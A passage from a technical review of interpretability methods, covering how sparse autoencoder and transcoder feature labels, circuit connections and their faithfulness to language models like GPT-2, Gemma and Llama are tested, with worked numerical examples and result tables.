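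5. A second passage gave a similar pattern, along with a feature for tokens such as "Springer" and "Neuroscience". This time a different attention head carried the information about the year.

When they finally looked at the examples, the feature did fire on semicolons in citations. The first passage contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Many of the citations have a comma before the year, but the researchers had found no comma feature. They took token 35 in the first passage for part of a surname, but counting tokens suggests that it was the comma. An attention head had probably carried the surname forward to it. The comma seems to matter little, since the activation of the feature under study was 12.5 on a citation with a comma and 12.1 without it. When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the comma still made little difference, but the activation was only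 about 4.9 in both cases, or about 40% of its original strength.

### How often the guesses were right

The paper's main text gives the number of case studies as nine in one place and eight in another. The appendix lists nine, two under the ordinary rules and seven restricted:

| Outcome | What the researchers guessed | What the examples showed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Semicolons in academic citations | The same |
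| Success | The token "All" | The same |
| Success | "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same |
| Success | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same |
| Success | Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same |
| Mostly a success | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" |
| Mostly a success | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same phrases in any text |
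| Failure | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A varied feature that depends on local context |
| Failure | Biology as a subject of study | Sciences in general, including economics |

The nine guesses (five successes, two near misses and two failures) are a small sample from a single layer, and the researchers graded their own guesses. The grades are also debatable, since the biology guess was too narrow but on the right subject, whereas one of the successes was mainly a prediction that a feature would have no clear pattern. Still, a guess as specific as semicolons in citations is very unlikely to be right by luck, so the circuits must contain information about what activates these features.

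In the study of "with a total estimated", many of the strongest examples matched the guess, and the researchers recognised mainly from the weaker ones that it had failed. If they had checked only the top few passages, they might have counted the guess as a success.

The study of a "caught" feature shows how a nearly correct label can hide a problem with the circuit. The feature activates at 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replace the earlier MLP layers, the activations are 16.5 and 9.0. A circuit built from these transcoders therefore couldn't fully explain why the feature activates more strongly on one use of the word than the other.

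A blind study tests a label together with the connections into the feature, because wrong connections should usually lead to a wrong guess. The study gives no evidence about how the feature affects later layers.

### An early strict test of labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL in two ways. The first test checks whether a neuron fires on everything its label covers and on nothing else. The researchers sampled 300 neurons from those with the best-scoring labels, which had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fires and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers that text.

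The neurons fired on 64% of the text that matched their labels, and 50% of the text they fired on matched those labels. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

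The researchers use a hypothetical neuron to explain how such labels can get high simulation scores. Suppose it fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", so the label is wrong about half of what it covers. The simulation score uses ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages exposes the mistake is about 0.5%.

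The second test checks whether the model uses the neurons for the concept in the label. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and save a neuron's value. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's value with the saved one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001.

They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons, choosing those that GPT-4's labels most confidently connected to a concept such as numbers, verbs or locations. For most tasks this worked about as well as swapping random neurons. Choosing neurons by how well their activations matched the relevant tokens worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The model evidently used MLP neurons for these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding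 them.

Later studies have tested labels in both directions too. The output tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, described earlier, check whether a label predicts what a feature does when amplified. A framework called FADE scores labels in several ways, three of which Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, apply to circuits made of cross-layer transcoder features:

- *Clarity* is high if a language model that sees only the label can write text that activates the feature.
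- *Purity* is high if the label separates passages with high activations from those with low ones.
- *Responsiveness* is high if natural text that fits the label reliably activates the feature.

On a task about documentation in Python code, circuits with 50 features per prompt in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.77, 0.68 and 0.74 on these measures. With 100 features per prompt, the scores fell to 0.62, 0.52 and 0.59, so the features that matter most to a task seem easier to label than the rest. Marks and colleagues similarly found that crowdworkers rated circuit features as more interpretable than random features. Average label scores for a whole dictionary may therefore understate the quality of the labels for features in a circuit.

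### Keeping a few features in the greater-than circuit

GPT-2 Small tends to continue the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier research had traced much of this behaviour to MLP layer 10. Using transcoder attributions, Dunefsky and colleagues found the same layer and an attention head in layer 9 that brings in information about the first year. The most important transcoder features in layer 10 fire on years in a certain range and promote the years after it.

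To test whether these features are enough, the researchers used all 100 prompts with first years from 1700 to 1799. They converted the model's scores for the two-digit endings into probabilities, then took the total for endings later than the first year and subtracted the total for the rest. If later endings total 0.9, the result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They then ranked the features by how much their activations vary across the prompts, kept the top k and set the others to zero.

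A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. But performance fell sharply when the researchers included the 24th feature, which raises the scores of all the endings by about the same amount.

They suggest that this flat effect might explain the fall, but raising every year's score by exactly the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 2 for a later year and 0 for an earlier one give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and adding 5 to both scores gives the same result. The fall must therefore come from small differences between the increases or from an indirect effect. One possible indirect effect is the normalisation before the model's final step, which shrinks every contribution when one feature adds a large vector. If the scores of 2 and 0 shrink to 1 and 0, the probabilities become 73%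 and 27%, so a feature could worsen the result without favouring any year.

This experiment supports the claim that a few features can provide most of layer 10's contribution to this task while the rest of the model runs normally. It tests the labels only indirectly and doesn't test the connections from earlier features.

### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues, is a more practical test of reading features from examples. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The task was to make it classify by profession without using any examples of female professors or male nurses.

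The researchers found a circuit of 67 features that explained the classifier's accuracy. They read the top-activating passages for each feature, along with the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those promoting words associated with women, and set them to zero. Finally, they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

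| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

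The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means it ignores gender. Removing the features lowered this rate from 87.4% to 54.0%. After retraining on the same flawed data, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data.

The most informative comparison is with features selected from balanced data. That method chose the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy, yet its accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower than with human judgement, so the readings of the examples did contain useful information. However, the judgements weren't blind, because the researchers had designed the data themselves and knew that gender was the problem. They also removed 82% of the circuit's features. Removing 55 at random would have shown how much the result depended on choosing the right ones.

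For SHIFT, the labels needed to be right only about whether a feature concerned profession. It is therefore good evidence for coarse labels, but it doesn't show that each feature had the precise meaning its label gave.

### Labelling a feature by steering

Removing a feature can reveal its role only on text where it is active. Steering works on any text, because the researcher adds the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, use the rule

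x ← x + α · m · d

where d is the feature's decoder vector, m is its highest activation in their data and α is 2 or −2. For each feature, they generated 72 steered texts from 12 prompts, and a language model compared them with 36 ordinary ones. They kept only features with a consistent effect, and labelled them by that effect.

Steering with any of four features in an early layer of Gemma 3 4B made the model stop playing a character and comment as an assistant, for example on how it would play the part. This might happen only because steering damages the instruction that assigns the role, so the researchers also steered later in the conversation, after the character had replied. Three of the four features still had the effect.

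However, adding twice the feature's highest activation goes far outside the normal range. It shows what the direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the feature does at its usual strength. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how well the slope predicts the effects of steering. For a change about as large as the feature's highest activation, the slope correctly predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that size, the effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

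### Selective features with little effect

Features that are active when a behaviour occurs may have little effect on it, although researchers often use this activity to find the features behind the behaviour. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that ranks features by how well their activations predict the answer put one feature first and another 23rd. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although it altered the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd, which raised the probability to 0.403. The slope closely predicted both changes in probability.

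They chose this example after seeing their results, but the overall results agree with it. Across four models, the slope correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. A linear probe, which predicts the score from the feature's activation, was right in only 17% to 35% of them. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. It used only the activation at the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that fire only on earlier tokens.

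Guo and colleagues also prove that observation alone generally can't determine how a model would respond to an intervention. If the activations in a set of prompts never vary in some direction, two models could give identical outputs on all of those prompts yet react in opposite ways to a change in that direction. The slope avoids this problem because it comes from the model's own computation.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reports that the most selective features may even be among the least influential. The experiment used GPT-2 Small and sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. Each of ten SAE features fired strongly when a particular name was the answer and much less when the same name appeared twice. Munigety measured how far removing each feature reduced the score of the right name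 relative to the other one:

| Feature | Selectivity | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between selectivity and effect is −0.56, but it weakens to about −0.24 without the first two rows. Ten features are enough to show that high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect, but too few to establish that more selective features tend to have smaller effects.

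When Munigety reworded the sentences, for example to "it was Tom who handed a book to", the same features still fired almost as strongly on their names, but the average effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the "Sid" feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A label can therefore correctly describe when a feature fires on new text even if an account of what the feature does no longer holds there.

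*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction that a probe uses to separate true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the direction changed it on only 6.8%, while removing 16 features that were both aligned with the direction and had a large slope changed it on 12.1%.

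Correlation did find influential neurons in the earlier test on GPT-2 XL, but that test swapped large groups of neurons. Correlation also worked best in the first layer, where a neuron's activation depends mostly on the token itself. Relying on correlation is riskier when a researcher picks a few features from a later layer.

### When removing one feature changes nothing

If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing one has no effect, even though the model uses both. Chen and colleagues found that this redundancy seriously affects work with cross-layer transcoders. They ranked features by replacing one activation at a time and measuring the change in the output. On average, only 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect, and the ranking was no better than random beyond about the first 200.

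Redundancy may not be the only reason. If the replacement value comes from a second prompt on which the feature has the same activation, the effect is zero whether or not other features duplicate it. This had a practical consequence on the name task. Chen and colleagues compared the predictions of small circuits with those of the full Gemma model, using a measure that is 0 when they are identical. With 50 features, circuits chosen by single replacements scored 0.81 and those chosen by slope scored 0.91. With 200 features, the scores were 0.76 and 0.52, so the slope was much better at finding features of moderate importance.

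To find features that depend on or duplicate one another, they compute

synergy = M(both) − M(first alone) − M(second alone)

where M is the amount of the behaviour that returns when the features do. If each feature alone restores everything, the synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. If only the pair works, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In Llama 3.2 1B, a feature for tokens that begin with J had a synergy of −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob" and +0.156 with one for given names. The first two seem to provide overlapping evidence, while the J feature and the given-name feature support each other.

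Removing several features together is another way to deal with redundancy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine features reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The effect varied greatly across combinations of SAE and task, and in one of them accuracy fell by only 4.3 percentage points.

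Munigety also removed 15 name features at once, and the model still answered 98% of the sentences correctly. This does not necessarily show redundancy, because the ten features in the table each respond to a different name. If the other five do too, removing all 15 took away only one feature that mattered for most sentences. The right name led by 3.7 on average, and removing any one of these features reduced that lead by far less.

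Removing a feature can also have no effect because the feature was never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature's decoder vector can match a concept's direction exactly while its encoder never fires when the concept is present. Removing the feature then changes nothing, even though steering with it may work. Researchers should therefore check whether a feature was active before concluding that it is unimportant.

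### Testing the whole circuit and its connections

Redundancy also matters for whole circuits. The faithfulness test described earlier keeps the circuit and removes everything else. If a model has two duplicate pathways, a circuit containing only one of them passes this test but leaves out half of the mechanism. Marks and colleagues therefore also do the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the behaviour survives because the other pathway is intact, the circuit is incomplete.

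"Sparse Feature Circuits" reports that, in subject–verb agreement tasks, removing only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the SAE error nodes left in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds. The rest of the model therefore could not easily replace the pathways in the feature circuits. The paper also runs the converse test, which keeps the circuit and removes the other nodes. Neither test checks the labels, since a circuit behaves the same whatever people call its features. A circuit can also pass both tests when the researcher has drawn the wrong connections between its features.

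The most direct way to test a connection is to change the earlier feature and measure the later one. Measuring the model's output is a poor substitute, because a duplicate feature later in the model can hide the effect.

Holding the intermediate features at their original values isolates the direct connection, while letting them respond gives the total effect, which can be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. The earlier experiment on "an accountant" measured both.

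## Whether the features and connections belong to the model

A label can fit a feature's top-activating examples, and even predict new ones, when the language model computes nothing that corresponds to the feature. This can happen because SAEs and transcoders are separate networks trained to match the model's activations, not its mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this matters more for transcoders than for SAEs, which only describe what a vector contains. A transcoder replaces a computation, and different computations can give the same result, as different sorting algorithms do. If a transcoder reaches the right output by a different method from the model's, predictions about the model based on the transcoder's circuits may be wrong on unfamiliar text.

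### A feature that the original layer doesn't have

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input with two ReLU neurons:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one data point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, until it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on this point and produces all three outputs. The real layer has no such neuron, but the extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three.

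The shortcut gives the right output but computes it differently from the real layer, so its slopes are different. Suppose the extra feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 on the repeated point, and the transcoder adds it to each of the three outputs. Raising x₁ by 0.1 then raises all three outputs by 0.1, whereas in the real layer it raises only y₁. When Olah penalised the difference between the transcoder's slopes and the layer's during training, the extra feature disappeared.

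Olah calls these results very preliminary. But web text also contains passages that recur many times, such as licences and legal notices. A transcoder could learn a feature for one of these passages even if the model has no such feature, and the feature's top-activating examples would still look consistent.

### Features that match a single neuron

One way to check whether a feature belongs to the model is to look for its counterpart in the original layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, does this for 13 public transcoders of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

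These models have gated MLP layers. In the notation used earlier, a neuron's activation is φ(g)·u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x. When the neuron is strongly active, this is usually close to g·u, and its slope with respect to the layer's input x is roughly

u·w_gate + g·w_up

If g and u are both 3, this is 3(w_up + w_gate). If g is 3 and u is −3, it is 3(w_up − w_gate). A gated neuron therefore has two main input directions, one for each sign of its activation, so the researchers count the two signs as separate units. Each unit also has an output direction, taken from the neuron's column in W₂.

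They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with a neuron's input direction and its decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the same neuron's output direction. A stricter version uses 0.7. Two random directions in the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't arise by chance. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a distinct cluster.

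They make up a small share of the features in most transcoders but a large share of the activity, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. These figures are for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with the looser threshold:

| Model | Neuron features, share of all features | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
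| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

With the stricter threshold, the share of activations averaged over the second half of each model ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. It is close to zero in the first layers of Gemma 3 4B. Attribution graphs show a similar pattern. Neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one (about 38%), and at most 33% in the first third.

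Neuron features also behave like their neurons. If we take one token on which a typical neuron feature fires and one on which it doesn't, we can tell them apart by the neuron's activation about 98% of the time. But the feature fires only about a third as often as the neuron, so a label for the feature may describe only part of what activates the neuron.

### Comparing slopes with the original layer

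The researchers then applied Olah's idea of comparing slopes. The Jacobian here is the table of slopes from every entry of the layer's input to every entry of its output, not from one feature to another. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the features active on a token:

J = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

where d_f and e_f are the decoder and encoder vectors of feature f. *Jacobian alignment* is the cosine similarity between this table and the MLP layer's own, with each table treated as one long vector. On Olah's repeated point, the real slopes between the first three inputs and outputs are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while all nine slopes of the shortcut are 1. The alignment is 3/(√3 × 3) = 0.58, even though the outputs are identical.

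In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, all the transcoder's features together had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP layer. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and the remaining features only about 0.05. The square of the alignment is the share of the layer's slopes that a group can account for after the best possible rescaling, so the neuron features can account for about 9% and the rest for about 0.25%. In the late layers of six Gemma transcoders, keeping an equal number of the model's most active neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

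Olah warns against expecting a perfect match. Suppose a model represents one concept with ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When only this concept is present, the layer's slopes have one large component for it and nine small ones for the other things. A good transcoder should ignore those nine. This could explain why the total is well below 1, but not why the features that match no neuron contribute so little. Combining neurons does not alone lower the score. If ten active neurons have directions at right angles to each other, a feature that combines them equally has the same alignment as a feature that copies one of them, 1/√10 or about 0.32.

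The researchers did not test how well the two groups of features predict the effects of larger interventions.

### Features that change with the random seed

A random seed determines the weights from which an SAE or transcoder starts training. If a feature belongs to the model, we would expect training with a different seed to find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of its match. Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no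 match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Features found by only one SAE had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated label. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same feature.

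Features that depend on the seed aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings more than three times as often as labels for stable features, which more often described phrases and broader groups of meanings.

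The unstable features of different runs also tended to lie in the same part of the activation space. An SAE seems to find the right region but divide it differently each time. An invented example with four dimensions shows how this can happen. One SAE might learn the directions

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another might learn

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

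Both sets cover the same space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so no feature counts as shared. The connections differ too. Suppose a later feature reads only the first dimension, with a weight of 1, and the stream is (2, 0, 0, 0). The first SAE represents this with one feature, which has an activation of 2 and contributes 2. The second uses four features, each with an activation of 1 and a contribution of 0.5. The total is 2 in both cases, but the first circuit has one strong connection and the second has four weak ones.

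For transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* connects seed stability to neurons. The researchers trained TopK transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with two seeds each. Their counts give the following shares:

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
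|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

Another run will almost certainly reproduce a feature that copies a neuron, but probably not other features. A larger transcoder adds few stable features. Even the largest has about 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if each sign counts separately. Stable features account for only 30% of activations in the smallest transcoder and 14% in the largest, so most of the activity on a token comes from features that another run would not reproduce.

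However, the reproducibility of features depends heavily on the training method. A transcoder of 262,000 features with the JumpReLU activation function had 67,000 recurring features, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. The other 54,000 or more recur without matching any neuron, so neuron features aren't the only reproducible ones. The researchers don't explain these other features. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

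The same qualification applies to how far features move in training. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder vectors of features that matched a neuron ended up roughly at right angles to their random starting directions. Those of other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs, so their directions are partly left over from the random start. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that ever fire moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

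The initial directions of the encoder vectors can also make a transcoder look more faithful than it is. When the researchers initialized these vectors at neuron directions, 92% of the features ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization. Matches between features and neurons in the public transcoders would be weaker evidence of faithfulness if their developers had initialized them at neuron directions.

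### Removing the features used for addition

A case study of arithmetic tests whether neuron features matter to what the model does. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a small subspace of the layer's output. In a public transcoder with 131,072 features, 87 features write strongly into this subspace. Of these, 63 closely match neurons and 24 match them less well. The researchers subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output and measured how often the model still added correctly:

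| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| The 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

The 87 features therefore account for most of what the neurons contribute to addition. It is less clear that the 63 neuron features account for all of that contribution. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The two groups may make overlapping contributions, so that the 24 matter only when the 63 are gone. Accuracy can also fall suddenly when many answers are close to changing, and subtracting the contribution of the 63 features twice reduced accuracy to 43.7%.

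### What transcoders find that neurons miss

The case for learned features has long depended on their being easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, found that 100 random SAE features were significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. As the sorting tests described earlier showed, restricting neurons to their strongest activations removes much of this difference, but not for concepts as specific as a pair of words.

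*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests this with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, the researchers searched the first six layers for the single unit whose activation best distinguished text containing the pair from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the unit's top-activating example contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs when the units came from a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, and for none when they were the model's own neurons. Combinations of neurons could still detect most pairs, but no single neuron responded specifically to one. The result depends on the transcoder, since two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B scored 21.7% and 2.6%.

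Transcoder features can also combine a few neurons into something easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them responds only to that colour. One, mentioned earlier, also fires on words for transparency, another responds to colours in general, and the third responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A transcoder feature that fires only on "red" has a decoder vector close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, with a similarity of 0.85. We can therefore trace the feature to particular neurons in the model, even though it is not itself a neuron feature.

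*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes MLP activations directly into groups of neurons that act together. The resulting features were about as interpretable as SAE features and better for steering.

Transcoders also reproduce the layer's output more accurately than a small number of neurons does. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero and passed the result through a trained linear map. The error in the layer's output was larger than with transcoders, but the model's final predictions were closer to those of the original model. This suggests that part of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on predictions. But the comparison favours neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to match the original model's predictions. Without the map, the selected neurons did badly.

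When a layer consists of sparse units, a transcoder can recover them reasonably well. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that each MLP output is the sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. Transcoder features matched these vectors 52.6% more closely than the features of an SAE trained on the layer's output. An ordinary MLP layer has no known set of true vectors to compare features against.

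### Circuits built from neurons

If many important features are copies of neurons, researchers could build the circuit from neurons instead. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for near-perfect results on subject–verb agreement. Their method, RelP, scores each neuron by multiplying its slope by its activation. When the data contain pairs of contrasting sentences, it multiplies the slope by the change in activation instead.

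The slope comes from a simplified version of the model. This version freezes the SiLU factor described earlier, and it also holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, as attribution graphs do. In gated layers, a neuron's activation then becomes c·g·u, where c is a fixed number. Multiplying each of g and u by its own slope gives c·g·u both times, so the two shares add up to twice the activation. RelP halves each share so that they sum to the activation. With c = 0.9, g = 2 and u = 3, each share is 2.7 instead of 5.4, and the total is 5.4. The method needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the RelP experiments.

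The researchers also tested connections by starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, removing weak connections, and measuring how much of the model's verb preference remained. Keeping about 100,000 connections was enough to preserve more than 80% of it. This is good evidence that the scores identify connections that matter, but 100,000 is too many for a person to read.

A second experiment gives an example of a readable neuron circuit. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a task researchers at Anthropic had studied in another model with cross-layer transcoders. RelP selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions, and sorted them into the six groups of the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations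 by a chosen factor changed the model's answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

The agreement between the two studies is encouraging because they used different models and different units. But the researchers already knew the six groups when they chose 9% of the neurons to fill them, and they chose a separate factor for each group. The steering results support the roles of the selected neurons but provide little evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

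### Missing steps in cross-layer transcoders

As the Copenhagen example suggested, the shorter paths of a cross-layer transcoder can leave out steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small Boolean model that such a transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step shortcuts.

Suppose a model takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer computes whether both are true. The answer is yes for only four of the 16 possible combinations of inputs. A cross-layer transcoder could learn one first-layer feature for each of these four and have it write the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder would be right on every input, but its graph would lack the intermediate results that the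 model uses.

Common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts, because an already active feature can write to another layer with little increase in the penalty. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. With an activation of 1, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a penalty of √4 = 2 units, while four separate features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 4 units.

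The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, but without knowing the true circuit, researchers can't tell which account is wrong. In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble a neuron (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). That fits the idea of shortcuts, but it would also happen if several layers of the model jointly computed one feature, which is the case cross-layer transcoders are meant to handle.

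### Connections that depend on a cutoff

The selection rule of a TopK SAE can create a connection in a feature circuit. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest scores, and three features have scores of 2.10, 1.70 and 1.69. Removing a feature in an earlier layer lowers the second score to 1.68. The second feature's activation then drops from 1.70 to 0, and the third feature's rises from 0 to 1.69. A researcher would see two large effects, although no score changed by more than 0.02.

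*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* measures how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. With a ReLU SAE, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

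This doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Farnik and colleagues that slopes correctly predicted 97.7% of changes in Jacobian SAEs. They counted individual pairs of features, most of which hardly affect each other, and looked at a single MLP layer. Removing one feature can leave nearly all later features unchanged and still push one or two across the cutoff.

An attribution graph usually keeps the original selection fixed, so it misses these jumps. For one pair of SAEs, predicting the new scores and selecting again reduced the typical error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But the more accurate activations were worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb would change. The features that enter and leave the selection imply a larger change in the model's activations than actually occurs. Part of what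 looks like one feature switching another on or off therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule.

The cutoff also makes circuits harder to reproduce. When the same study transferred a graph from one SAE to another trained with a different seed, much of the graph disappeared, and the missing part belonged to features just below the second SAE's cutoff.

### Choosing between features and neurons

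In the later layers of an ordinary model, it makes sense to first compare each important transcoder feature with the neurons, which takes two cosine similarities and no text. If a neuron matches, the feature's examples may still give the clearer label, since the feature fires more selectively. But the researcher can test that label by changing the neuron in the original model, so the result doesn't depend on how well the transcoder approximates the layer.

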